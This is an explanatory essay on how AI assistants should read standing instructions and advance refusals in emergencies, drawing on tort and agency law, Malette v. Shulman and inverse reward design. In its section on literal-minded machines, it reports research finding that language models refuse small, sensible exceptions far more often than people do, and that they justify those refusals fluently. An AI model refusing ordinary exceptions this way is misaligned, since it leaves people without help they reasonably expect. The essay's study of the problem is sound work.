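# How autonomous systems should read earlier instructions and advance consent in an emergency

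## An earlier instruction, an emergency and no time to ask

People often tell a machine in advance what it should or may do. With home assistants, care robots and other systems that act on their own, those words can matter in situations the speaker never pictured, including emergencies in which nobody can ask the speaker anything. Doctors and lawyers have long faced the same problem with patients who cannot speak, and much of the evidence on how a system should treat earlier words comes from their experience.

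A standing instruction, such as "lock the front door at ten every night", is one that the person giving it intends to hold until they withdraw it. Advance consent is permission or refusal that a person records before the situation it applies to. Its best-known legal form is the advance directive, a document in which a person states treatment wishes, or names a decision-maker, for a time when they cannot decide. The same sentence can be both a standing instruction and an advance refusal. Someone who tells a smart lock "never let my brother in" is instructing the lock and also refusing the brother entry.

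An emergency, here, is a situation in which serious harm is near, nobody can ask the person in time, and waiting is itself a choice with consequences. American tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as battery) has a similar test for when a rescuer may touch someone without permission. Kenneth Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes it from a 2017 draft by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes systematic statements of American law. The rescuer must reasonably believe that the act is necessary to reduce a risk to life or health, that the risk substantially outweighs the person's interest in being left alone, and that there is no time to get consent from the person or anyone authorized to consent for them. The rescuer must also have no reason to believe that the person would have refused. The definition of emergency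 used here leaves out that last condition because, when someone has left instructions, the dispute is about whether they would have refused.

When a system detects an emergency and does nothing, the harm continues, and that inaction is a decision its builders made when they set the default. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people will not be able to direct very fast systems from moment to moment, so the systems need to make sound decisions by default in situations nobody foresaw. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, similarly want designers to give a robot the means to recognise an emergency and work out that breaking a norm may be necessary, so that it does not just stand by. Inaction may still be right, and some people have asked for exactly that, but it needs a reason.

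### Ana and Ben

Ana has a home assistant that can call an ambulance. After it calls one twice when nothing is wrong, she tells it, "Never call an ambulance for me again." Eight months later, the assistant finds her unresponsive on the floor.

Ben is terminally ill. After a long talk with his doctor, he gave his own assistant the same instruction, word for word. The assistant also finds him on the floor and gets no response.

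The four main views on what the assistant should do with the sentence do not give the same answers for both people.

| Reading | What the system acts on | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | What the words say, whatever the speaker had in mind | No call | No call |
| Intended reading | What the speaker meant when giving the instruction, including the cases they wanted it to cover | Probably call | Probably no call |
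| Predicted choice | What the person would decide now, if someone could ask | Probably call | Probably no call, unless he has changed his mind |
| Interests reading | What is best for the person now, with the earlier words as one consideration among others | Call | Depends on what an ambulance crew could do for him |

Only the literal reading has to treat Ana and Ben alike, because it uses only the wording of their instructions. On the intended reading, the two false alarms matter a lot because they suggest that Ana was complaining about calls made while she was well. Ben's talk with his doctor suggests that he had an emergency like this one in mind. Neither inference is certain. Ana may also dread hospitals, and Ben may have been thinking of his illness rather than of choking on bread.

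The intended reading and the predicted choice agree in the table, but they can differ if the story changes slightly. Suppose that eight months ago Ana was so angry that she did mean every ambulance, for any reason, and that she has since regretted it without telling the assistant. The intended reading then rules out the call, but the predicted choice requires it. The literal and intended readings concern the day she spoke, while the other two concern the day she is on the floor, so anything that has changed in between affects those two directly. The predicted choice closely resembles substituted judgment in medicine, the standard by which a stand-in decides as the patient would have decided.

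For Ben, the interests reading is the least settled of the four. A crew might ease his pain or reverse something unrelated to his illness. They might also take him to a hospital where he would spend his last days against his wishes. Many accounts of what is good for a person include having their considered refusal respected.

All of this assumes that the assistant has the relevant facts. If it stored the sentence but kept no record of the false alarms or the doctor, it cannot tell the two cases apart and has little evidence of what the instruction was intended to mean.

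The assistant may also have options between calling and not calling, such as sounding an alarm or ringing a neighbour who has a key. A holding action is a step like these that limits harm while keeping open the choice between the possible readings of the instruction. Whether one exists depends on the facts. If Ana's heart has stopped, for example, a neighbour who needs fifteen minutes to arrive would come too late.

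### Kinds of consent

Ana's sentence is a refusal, and the law has well-developed terms for when a person's permission is present, absent or irrelevant. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, applied those terms to robotics. They start from an experimental finding that people generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front rather than from behind. Then they describe a robot that comes from behind to push someone out of the path of a car. The person would presumably have agreed if there had been time to ask. The researchers use the tort law of consent to explain why the push is acceptable despite the usual preference.

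Actual consent is the person's own willingness. A diner may express it ("you may take my plate"), or a waiter may infer it when the diner pushes the plate aside. Simons calls actual consent the gold standard and holds that the law should rely on other kinds only when it is unavailable.

Consent is apparent when a person is unwilling but the actor reasonably believes otherwise. In an example Simons bases on an 1891 case, a ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then stands in the line and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable.

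The push falls under presumed consent, where the actor knows that the person has not consented but acts in the reasonable belief that they would if asked. In the fullest version that Sarathy and colleagues give, a child chases a ball into traffic and a bystander shoves him clear, breaking his arm. The bystander is not liable. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, set three conditions in a nearly identical case involving a truck: the evidence that the person would agree must be overwhelmingly strong, there must be no time to ask, and the act must avert a serious loss rather than merely bring a benefit. Simons explains that without such strict conditions, a doctor could skip asking and treat each patient based on an estimate of what the typical patient wants.

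Constructive consent goes further, since it excuses an act despite the person's open objection. The example from Sarathy and colleagues is a police officer who makes a protesting driver wait at the scene of an accident. This part of their list is out of date. They cite Simons's work from 2017, when the American Law Institute's draft still had a section on such consent, limited to trivial intrusions such as brushing past someone on a crowded bus. By 2019 the draft of the Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* listed only actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent and the emergency doctrine, and its drafters advised courts to stop using the constructive category. Where an act is lawful over someone's objection, they wrote, courts should name the real ground, such as necessity or self-defence. The Institute approved the Restatement in May 2021, according to *A Negligence Claim for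 Rape*, a law review article by two people who had worked on it. Simons still argues for dropping constructive consent entirely, in the abstract of a new article, which LexBlog (2026) published in July. Geisinger (2021), in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*, reports that a large number of cases still use the older terms, and that many commentators think only actual consent should be called consent.

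The last kind, reluctant consent, has no separate standing in law. Suppose a taxi driver takes a route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and the passenger looks away and says nothing. The driver may well have a legal defence. Sarathy and colleagues think the driver should still notice the passenger's discomfort and look for another route, as a matter of how people ought to behave rather than of liability.

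The Tufts group leave partly open how far a robot may rely on presumed consent. They advise designers that a robot can presume consent when a person is about to be run over. But in their research agenda they ask whether a robot should ever presume consent, and whether designers should restrict the practice to a few specific behaviours, because it limits people's right to decide for themselves.

Ana's case is harder than the car case because Ana, unlike the pedestrian, said something beforehand. Presumed consent and the emergency doctrine both fail if the rescuer has reason to believe that the person would have refused, so the assistant's case for calling depends on whether Ana's sentence from eight months ago is such a reason. Simons argues that a doctor should be liable for battery if she transfuses an unconscious patient who she knows has signed a form clearly rejecting blood transfusion,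 even if the patient refused out of a fear of needles. The philosopher David Enoch would give more weight to a refusal that comes from a person's deepest commitments, such as a Christian Scientist's, than to one that comes from a fear the person might be glad to lose. Simons sees some force in the distinction but wants the law to ignore it, provided there is adequate proof that each patient wanted no transfusion under any circumstances. Enoch's distinction could justify treating Ben and Ana differently even if both had meant every word. Simons's approach would require adequate proof that Ana wanted no ambulance under any circumstances, and it is doubtful that two false alarms and an irritated sentence are enough.

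The kind of signal Ana gave also matters. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for the moment, revoke it or make it conditional. A diner who covers a wine glass and says "not yet" has only withheld consent. Ana had let the assistant make calls before, so she revoked a permission, and she attached no condition. Anyone who reads "unless I am really ill" into her words is adding a condition she did not state. The law allows people to revoke consent at any time, and presumably Ana could have taken back her refusal just as freely during those eight months, but she cannot do so while she is on the floor.

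The comparison with tort law has limits. The assistant makes a phone call and does not touch Ana, and the paramedics who come will make their own judgment. Consent doctrine also mostly settles whether someone who acted is liable, and it gives little help in deciding whether someone who stood by did wrong. Sarathy and colleagues offer the legal categories as a guide to social norms, not as rules that bind robots.

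### What a system could be aligned with

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or value, has its own version of the four readings. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sorted the possible targets of alignment into instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the same list for AI assistants under the question "alignment with what?"

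Instructions correspond to the literal reading, and expressed intentions to the intended reading. Gabriel illustrates the danger of the literal reading with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. To act on expressed intentions, a system needs a good grasp of language and culture, and Gabriel notes that the intentions may still be irrational or misinformed.

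The predicted choice does not quite fit either of Gabriel's two kinds of preference. Revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, are poor evidence here because behaviour informs an observer only about choices people actually face. Gabriel names emergencies as a case where such evidence is scarce though the stakes may be high, and Ana has perhaps never before lain unconscious while a machine had to choose for her. Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts, which is not quite the same as what she would say if someone could ask her. She might mistake a stroke for a fainting fit and refuse an ambulance that she would want at once if she were informed. Anyone who defends the predicted choice has to say whether they mean what Ana would say or what she would want if informed.

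The interests reading concerns what is good for Ana, and Gabriel lists autonomy, along with health and security, among the goods that common accounts of well-being recognise. Overriding Ana's words therefore harms her autonomy, which is one of her interests, even when the only aim is her good.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives a general reason why these targets differ: instructions, intentions and preferences can each be misinformed, irrational or unethical. However, Gabriel's definitions don't specify when a person must hold the intention or preference. A person's intention in March may differ from their preference in November simply because eight months have passed. This gap matters more for a standing instruction, which may be carried out months after it was given, than for an order carried out immediately.

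The last item, values, matches none of the four readings. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Gabriel favours this target partly because it can combine the others, for example by following a person's directions within fixed limits. It also lets the system consider people outside Ana's home, such as other patients who may need the same ambulance. A later paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. They might reasonably agree on one standard for a device that Ana bought to watch for falls and another for a kitchen speaker that can also make phone calls.

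## The view that the words should be followed as given

Defenders of the literal reading can accept that it sometimes leads to bad results, as it did for King Midas, and still argue that the person who gave the instruction should be the one who decides. If the assistant follows Ana's words as given, it carries out the decision she made eight months ago, and only she can change that decision, by changing the words. If the assistant may act on its own estimate of what she meant, or of what would be good for her, the decision passes to the assistant and the company that built it, even when the estimate is right.

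Ana can also predict what a machine that takes her words literally will do, because she knows what she told it. Afterwards, she or her family can check whether it followed her instruction using only the instruction and a log of its calls. Checking a machine that interprets instructions is harder, because somebody has to judge whether its interpretation of her instruction was reasonable, and a fluent system can produce a reason for almost any act.

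Legal philosophers make a similar argument about rules in general. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) summarises Frederick Schauer's view that applying a rule's text takes less time and effort than looking for the best answer in every case. Schauer adds that judges who keep to the text will often do better overall than judges who weigh everything, because weighing everything is difficult and leads to more mistakes. Alexander and Sherwin, quoted in the same article, argue that people who were perfectly good but not all-knowing would still need determinate rules, because meaning well is not enough to know what the right act is. A home assistant with perfectly good aims could likewise misjudge what it detects in Ana's kitchen.

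### The card in Mrs Malette's purse

Supporters of the literal reading can cite *Malette v. Shulman*, a 1990 decision of the Ontario Court of Appeal. In 1979, Georgette Malette was brought unconscious to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision. David Shulman, the doctor working in the emergency department, found severe head and face injuries and heavy bleeding. He ordered intravenous fluids, the standard step before giving blood. At about this time, a nurse found a card in Mrs Malette's purse, printed in French and signed, but undated and unwitnessed. The card identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that she be given no blood or blood products under any circumstances. It also stated that she fully realised the implications and had no religious objection to substitutes such as Ringer's lactate, one of the fluids Shulman had already ordered.

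Her blood pressure then dropped sharply. Shulman knew about the card, but he decided that she needed blood to preserve her life and health, and he gave the transfusions himself. About three hours after he started, her daughter arrived, objected, and signed a release of liability and a document prohibiting transfusions. He refused to stop. He had the doubts about the card that anybody might have about an old instruction. Mrs Malette might have left the faith since signing it, or signed under pressure from family or peers. She might not have known the medical risks, and she might have changed her mind if she had been awake to hear that she could die.

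Mrs Malette recovered very well and sued. The trial judge found no negligence and thought the treatment might well have saved her life, but he held Shulman liable for battery and awarded her $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Justice Robins, writing for the court, held that the emergency doctrine could not protect Shulman, because it rests on the assumption that the patient would agree, and Shulman knew that she had refused. Robins wrote that Mrs Malette had in effect issued "standing orders".

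Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal counts only if the doctor has had a chance to explain the risks. Robins replied that Mrs Malette had written her instructions for situations where no such conversation is possible, so the lack of one could not cancel them. He found no evidence for any of Shulman's doubts, and he took her carrying the card as a sign that she still stood by it. Shulman also asked the court to reduce the damages to a nominal sum because he had acted competently and in good faith. Robins thought this argument had some merit, but he let the award stand because the trial judge had found that the battery caused Mrs Malette mental and emotional suffering.

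The judgment also addresses the worry that a doctor could be sued whichever way he acts. Robins wrote that a doctor who honours such a card breaches no duty, even if the patient dies, and that people who choose to carry the cards must accept the consequences. A defender of the literal reading would likewise say that someone who gives a machine an instruction has the authority to decide and is responsible for the consequences.

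However, the case supports the literal reading less than it first appears to, because the Ontario Court of Appeal did not hold that the words bound Shulman whatever Mrs Malette had in mind. Robins relied on the facts that the card was clear, that it covered a single procedure ordinary people understand, and that she had plainly contemplated this kind of emergency. He also said that the doctor could have treated her as in any other emergency if there had been evidence casting doubt on whether the card expressed her true wishes. Since her words matched what she meant, the court had to decide only whether they outweighed a doctor's view of what she needed. Ana's two false alarms might well count as the kind of evidence that Mrs Malette's case lacked. The judgment does not settle Ben's case either, because the court expressly set aside terminally ill patients who refuse treatment in advance to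 die with dignity.

### How people apply a rule's text

Experiments on rule reading suggest that most people give the text more weight than the purpose. Struchiner and colleagues used rules such as "no shoes in the house", which a host makes to keep the floor clean. A guest in new shoes breaks the rule's text but leaves the floor clean. Schauer calls this overinclusion, because the text forbids something that does not harm the rule's purpose. A barefoot guest who has walked through mud obeys the text but dirties the floor, which is underinclusion. Across four rules and 200 volunteers, the probability that a participant saw a violation was 62 percent for overinclusion and 22 percent for underinclusion. Participants split over a more sympathetic case in another of the group's studies, where 48 percent thought that a guide dog broke a restaurant's rule against dogs. Ana's sentence is overinclusive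 if she only wanted to stop needless callouts.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a preference for the text in a survey experiment across 15 countries, though its strength varied a good deal among them. Legal experts showed it more strongly than laypeople. To find out where the preference comes from, the researchers had people play a two-player game that rewarded them for coordinating without communicating, and these incentives made the players keep more closely to the literal meaning. The proposed explanation is that people who disagree about the morality of an act can still agree on what the words mean, so they can coordinate by following the words.

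In an emergency, an unconscious speaker also cannot communicate, and several parties, such as the assistant, a relative and an ambulance crew, may need to reach the same answer. The coordination argument therefore has some force here. But agreement is of little use to Ana if everyone agrees to leave her on the floor.

Emergencies also leave little time, which seems to make people less likely to follow the text. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,473 participants. In two of them, some participants had to decide under time pressure and others after a forced delay. Judgments that went against the letter of the rule were stronger under time pressure than after the delay.

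Even so, people in a hurry do not abandon the text. Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, gave 119 people eight seconds for each decision. Participants judged that a rule had been violated 65 percent of the time when someone had broken only its text, and 26 percent of the time when someone had defeated only its purpose. They took longer over these mixed cases than over cases where text and purpose agreed. The two sets of results are compatible because eight seconds was a loose limit, with a median answer time of three seconds or less, and the experiment had no slower group for comparison.

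Another experiment by Flanagan and colleagues is perhaps the best empirical support for the literal reading. They asked 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland about rules that had either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a power plant admits only trained personnel to its control room, either for safety or to hide inhumane research on radiation. If people depart from the text to serve the rule-maker's aim, they should see defeating that aim as a violation whether it is good or bad. But defeating the aim made participants clearly more likely to see a violation only when the aim was good. Where they departed from the text, they seem to have followed their own moral view of the incident. A defender of the literal reading can fear the same of a machine whose makers claim that it acts on what Ana meant.

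Participants in all these experiments judged whether someone had broken or complied with a rule, not what anyone should do. A person can think the guide dog broke the restaurant's rule and still want the owner to let it in. Someone could likewise agree that calling an ambulance breaks Ana's instruction and still think the assistant should call.

### Machines that keep to the letter

Even a machine that follows the words exactly may misjudge the situation it applies them to. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of such failures, and roboticists have also discussed them. They use "literal-minded" to describe a machine that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in.

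Suppose the person on the floor is Ana's sister, who is staying the night. Ana's instruction does not cover her. An assistant that mistakes her for Ana will still make no call, and it will log that it followed the instruction. Anyone who checks the log against the instruction will find nothing wrong, because the log also identifies her as Ana. This weakens the claim that obedience is easy to verify. It also counts against letting machines interpret instructions, since a machine that cannot detect its own errors about the situation will sometimes override an instruction for a bad reason.

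Language models have shown a different kind of rigidity, even when they have all the relevant facts. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a possible exception at six levels of severity. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25. In another, a driver is waiting at a red light, with no other cars on the road, when someone faints on the sidewalk ahead. They gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

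Most people made the small exceptions: 92.3 percent bought the flour at $10.01, and 83.3 percent ran the red light to help the person who had fainted. They became stricter as the breach grew. A majority would deliver a pizza to a customer just outside the shop's ten-mile limit, but 90.6 percent refused when the customer lived 15 miles beyond it. The models usually refused whatever the size of the breach. Across the 60 combinations of scenario and severity, OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in every one, Anthropic's in all but two, Meta's in all but five and Google's in all but twelve. The models were most flexible on two of the ten scenarios, one of which was the red light, the closest to an emergency.

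DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to bring the models' decisions closer to people's. Telling the models to reason within an ethical theory made little difference. GPT-4o refused to pay the extra cent on consequentialist grounds, because the friend might be upset, then on grounds of duty, and then on grounds of virtue, because overspending would be a small breach of integrity. This supports the worry that a fluent system can justify almost anything. The model was defending obedience, but similarly flexible arguments could be used to justify departing from an instruction. Having a model reason step by step helped only slightly. For GPT-4o mini, it cut the average gap between the model's refusal rate and the human rate from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

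Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained two models on the participants' yes-or-no answers, either alone or with the reasons people had given.

| Training | GPT-4o: average gap from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap from people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
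| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

The reasons helped GPT-4o a great deal, although it saw only 50 per scenario. Gemini did slightly better with the answers alone. The last row is the most relevant to emergencies, because nobody can train a machine on every emergency in advance. To check whether the trained models had simply become more lenient everywhere, the researchers shuffled the severity levels and compared the models' refusals with people's. The match was worse, so the models had learned something about how much a breach matters. OpenAI's platform rejected several training sets, so the researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o on at most five scenarios, which did not include the red light.

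The study measures agreement with a sample of American laypeople, which does not show that the exceptions were right. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policy more closely, and that rigidity may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many people. Only two of the ten scenarios involve a helper carrying out one individual's wishes, and that person does not refuse help for herself in either one. The models tested are also no longer current, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the newest systems would refuse.

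The results nevertheless raise a problem for the claim that literal machines are predictable. If nine people in ten would buy the flour at $10.01, the friend who set the limit probably expects her shopper to do the same, and a literal shopper would surprise her. Literal obedience is easy to predict for someone who has thought the case through, but other people will tend to expect what a sensible person would do.

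### Writing the exceptions in

A defender of the literal reading can reply that anyone who wants an exception can write it in. On her card, Mrs Malette refused blood but accepted substitutes for it. Ana could have told the assistant never to call an ambulance unless she was unconscious, and it would then have called without guessing. This keeps the decision with her, although no one can list every case in advance.

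The reply is also fairer to some speakers than to others. The Ontario Court of Appeal made patients responsible for the consequences of their cards because they had chosen to carry the cards for use in an emergency. Ben prepared his instruction with similar care. Ana spoke in irritation after two false alarms, perhaps without thinking of a real emergency. It seems harsh to hold her responsible for not stating an exception.

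On the literal reading, the assistant doesn't call an ambulance for Ana or Ben. Ben probably gets what he asked for, and he could count on it beforehand because the assistant had no power to reconsider his words. Ana may die because she complained about false alarms. Defenders of the literal reading can accept her death in order to give people like Ben that assurance. If they instead treat the false alarms as evidence of what she meant, they are no longer reading her words literally.

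Ben's assurance is incomplete, however, because his instruction mentions only an ambulance. On a strictly literal reading, the assistant may still ring a neighbour who has a key, and the neighbour might then call an ambulance. Ringing the neighbour could lead to Ana's rescue, but in Ben's case it could bring the crew he refused. The assistant could rule out that call only by considering what Ben was trying to prevent.

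## The view that the words should be read for what the person meant

To work out what Ben was trying to prevent, the assistant has to look past his literal words to what he meant. People do this for one another all the time. Suppose two parents going out for the evening tell the babysitter, "Keep the children in the house." The kitchen catches fire, and she takes the children into the street. She has gone against the words, but hardly anyone would say she disobeyed, because she knew the parents were thinking of bedtime and traffic.

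*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice to show that a speaker can convey more than a sentence literally means. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. The listener reasons that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

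An omission is informative only if the speaker had the alternative in mind. Someone who talks about the apples has presumably looked at them. Ana made no exception for real emergencies, but she was thinking about two needless callouts, and the word "again" in her sentence refers back to them. Her omission therefore doesn't show that she wanted no exception. Mrs Malette's card refused blood and accepted substitutes, so she had plainly considered what a doctor might want to give her. It would be hard to argue that she had forgotten to add an exception.

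Most instructions are more like the parents' than Mrs Malette's. People give them to deal with a problem they are facing, and they use words like "never" because a general word is quicker than a list of cases. As a result, the words cover situations the speaker did not consider. On this view, the system should not assume that the speaker made a decision about those situations.

### Instructions in the law of agency

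Agency law governs people (agents) who act on behalf of someone else (the principal) and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. Kolt (2025) applies this law to AI systems in *Governing AI Agents*. He quotes the main American statement of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which an agent must interpret the principal's words and conduct and infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done".

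Kolt relies here on Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter. DeMott observes that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose, perhaps because the agent has better training or because the principal thinks it impossible to spell out every contingency in advance. Reasonable interpretation can even require the agent to depart from an explicit instruction, and an agent who is unsure may have a duty to ask.

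Desai and Riedl (2026) illustrate this test with an errand in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. At three in the afternoon, a manager tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager says it is urgent but doesn't mention a price, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same knowledge, could have believed the manager would accept the expense.

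The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) looks to the agent's reasonable belief about the principal's wishes "at the time of taking action", and requires that belief to rest on what the principal has said or done. Agency law therefore falls between the intended reading and the predicted choice. If Ana had remarked in the sixth month that she was glad the assistant was there in case she had a stroke, an agent would have to take that into account, even though the remark would not show for certain what she meant eight months ago.

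Agency law does not transfer directly to software. Desai and Riedl point out that an agency relationship requires mutual consent, which a program cannot give, and that the law disciplines agents through the threat of lost pay and liability, which does not deter a program. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to meet them. Reasonable interpretation can be one of those goals, since a court can apply that standard to a device's actions without deciding whether the device has beliefs.

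### When nobody can reach the principal

An agent who is unsure would normally ask, but there may be no time. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, which dates from 1872, lets an agent disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has nearly the same rule.

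Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives a more general American rule. If unforeseen circumstances arise and asking the principal is impracticable, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss, even if that would normally require specific permission. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters explains that common-law courts also recognise agency of necessity, in which an emergency allows one person to bind another without any agreement between them. The article *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* calls this doctrine fragmented. It extends from commercial agents with formal contracts to strangers who step in uninvited, and its branches share little beyond the necessity itself and the difficulty of communicating.

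These rules support a call for Ana, but they only partly support reading instructions for what the person meant. The two statutes openly grant a power to disobey that depends on the principal's interest, whatever the principal meant. The textbook rule comes closer because it is limited to unforeseen circumstances, and people who give an instruction without foreseeing an emergency probably don't mean it to apply in one. Ben did foresee his emergency, so the textbook rule gives the assistant little reason to override him. The statutes may not either, since it is not clear that an ambulance would be in his interest.

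The statutes also cover only "the subject of the agency". If Ana bought an assistant to control her heating, the argument that calling an ambulance is part of its job would be weak. A rule about preventing losses to a principal also fits goods and money better than medical treatment. In medicine, as Shulman found, a clear refusal can bind a doctor even when the doctor is certain that the patient needs the treatment she refused.

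### Treating the instruction as evidence

Inverse reward design is a mathematical version of the intended reading. A reward function is a rule for scoring what a robot does, and the robot tries to get the highest score it can. A designer who writes one usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the rule works in those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and should interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for. In simplified form:

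P(true goal | stated goal, setting) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, setting) × P(true goal)

The left side is the probability that a person has a certain true goal, given what they said and the setting they said it for. The middle term is the probability that a person with that goal would say those words in that setting. The last term is the probability of that goal before the person said anything. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot calculates the right side for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to one.

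Hadfield-Menell and colleagues specify the middle term by assuming that people tend to choose words that would work well, by their own true standards, in the setting they have in mind. The probability that a person states a given goal is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that goal would produce in that setting. The number β measures how good the robot assumes the person is at stating goals. If β is zero, the words carry no information. If β is very large, the robot assumes that the person chose almost the best possible words for that setting, but it still does not assume that those words suit other settings.

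In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to keep to dirt paths where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, and her reward doesn't account for lava. When the robot comes across lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the reward literally, because the score for lava is arbitrary.

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities for Alice's true goal: either lava does not matter, or the robot must never touch it. Both goals call for the same behaviour in a world without lava, so Alice was equally likely to write this reward whichever one she had. The middle term is therefore the same for both and cancels out. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two goals, they stay equal, and the robot knows that Alice's reward gives no information about whether lava matters.

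That result depends on Alice's test map having contained no lava. If the map had contained lava and she wanted the robot to avoid it, she would have been very unlikely to write a reward that ignored it. As an illustration, the chance of her writing that reward might be 5 percent if she wanted lava avoided and 90 percent if she did not. The same reward would then be strong evidence that she did not mind lava, lowering the probability that she wanted it avoided from one half to about 5 percent.

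To stay out of the lava, the robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it sample plausible true goals and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. They tested this in a simulated grid world where the training map held only dirt, grass and the target, while 5 percent of the test map was lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had simple terrain labels, and it also did well with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted everything into dirt, grass or target. A robot that followed the reward literally did worse because the classifier could easily mistake some lava for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to reason from plans based on the classifier's labels, which made Alice's goal and the uncertainty about it harder to work out. An assistant that could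 classify Ana only as "active" or "resting" could likewise classify her as resting when she was lying on the floor.

### Ana and Ben in the formula

The same calculation can be run with two possible meanings of "Never call an ambulance for me again": "don't call while I am well" and "no ambulance, whatever happens". The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Person and meaning | Probability beforehand | Chance of these words, given that meaning | Probability afterwards |
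|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: not while I am well | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Ana: no ambulance at all | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Ben: not while I am well | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Ben: no ambulance at all | 50% | 60% | 92% |

Ana's words fit the second meaning better than the first, so the probability of the second doubles. It remains low because few people want to be left unconscious on the floor, and an irritated person could easily use these words to complain about false alarms. Ben, by contrast, had no false alarms to complain about and had just discussed his death with a doctor.

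The other options the speaker had also matter. Suppose Ana had filled in a form that offered both "never call" and "call only if I am unconscious", and had ticked "never call". If she had wanted help when unconscious, she would almost certainly have ticked the second box. If the chance that she ticked the wrong box is 2 percent, instead of the 30 percent used before, the probability that she wanted no ambulance at all rises to about 61 percent.

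The meaning of an instruction also depends on how the person expected the machine to interpret it. In inverse reward design, the person chooses a reward based on how they expect the robot to act on it. Someone who believes that a device takes everything literally has reason to choose words carefully, so "never" from that person is stronger evidence that they meant it without exception than "never" from someone who expects the device to use common sense. A manufacturer that tells customers how its assistant interprets instructions therefore changes what the assistant can infer from them.

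The least reliable number in the calculation is the probability assigned beforehand. For Ana, it comes from a guess about what people in general want, so Simons's worry about doctors who treat everyone as the typical patient applies here. If Ana belonged to a community in which one person in five refuses hospital care, the chance that she meant her instruction to cover every ambulance would be about a third instead of a tenth. Whoever builds the assistant chooses the probability it starts from, and the person who needs help may never have seen it.

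Ben's case shows another limit. Given his talk with the doctor, he probably meant to refuse an ambulance if he collapsed from his illness. If he is choking on bread, he is in the same position as Alice with the lava, because the setting in which he spoke may not have included anything like choking. His words are then weak evidence of what he wants, and the assistant has to rely on other evidence of what he would choose, which is a different question from what he meant.

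Even a correct calculation does not settle what to do. Rewards are only relative, so the robot needs a baseline to compare its plans with before it can find the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. When they used the robot's starting position, the robot tended to stay where it was if the evidence was poor, which is sensible at the edge of a lava field. An assistant built that way would do nothing whenever it was unsure, and Ana would stay on the floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will make the best use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, but in an emergency nobody can answer them.

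The evidence for the method is also thin. The researchers tested it in a simple grid world with linear rewards, and they either drew the written rewards at random or chose them themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list tests with people as future work, along with a better model of how people make mistakes. Their current model treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes may lean in one direction, as when someone exaggerates in anger, which Ana may have done.

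### What she had in mind and what she let others know

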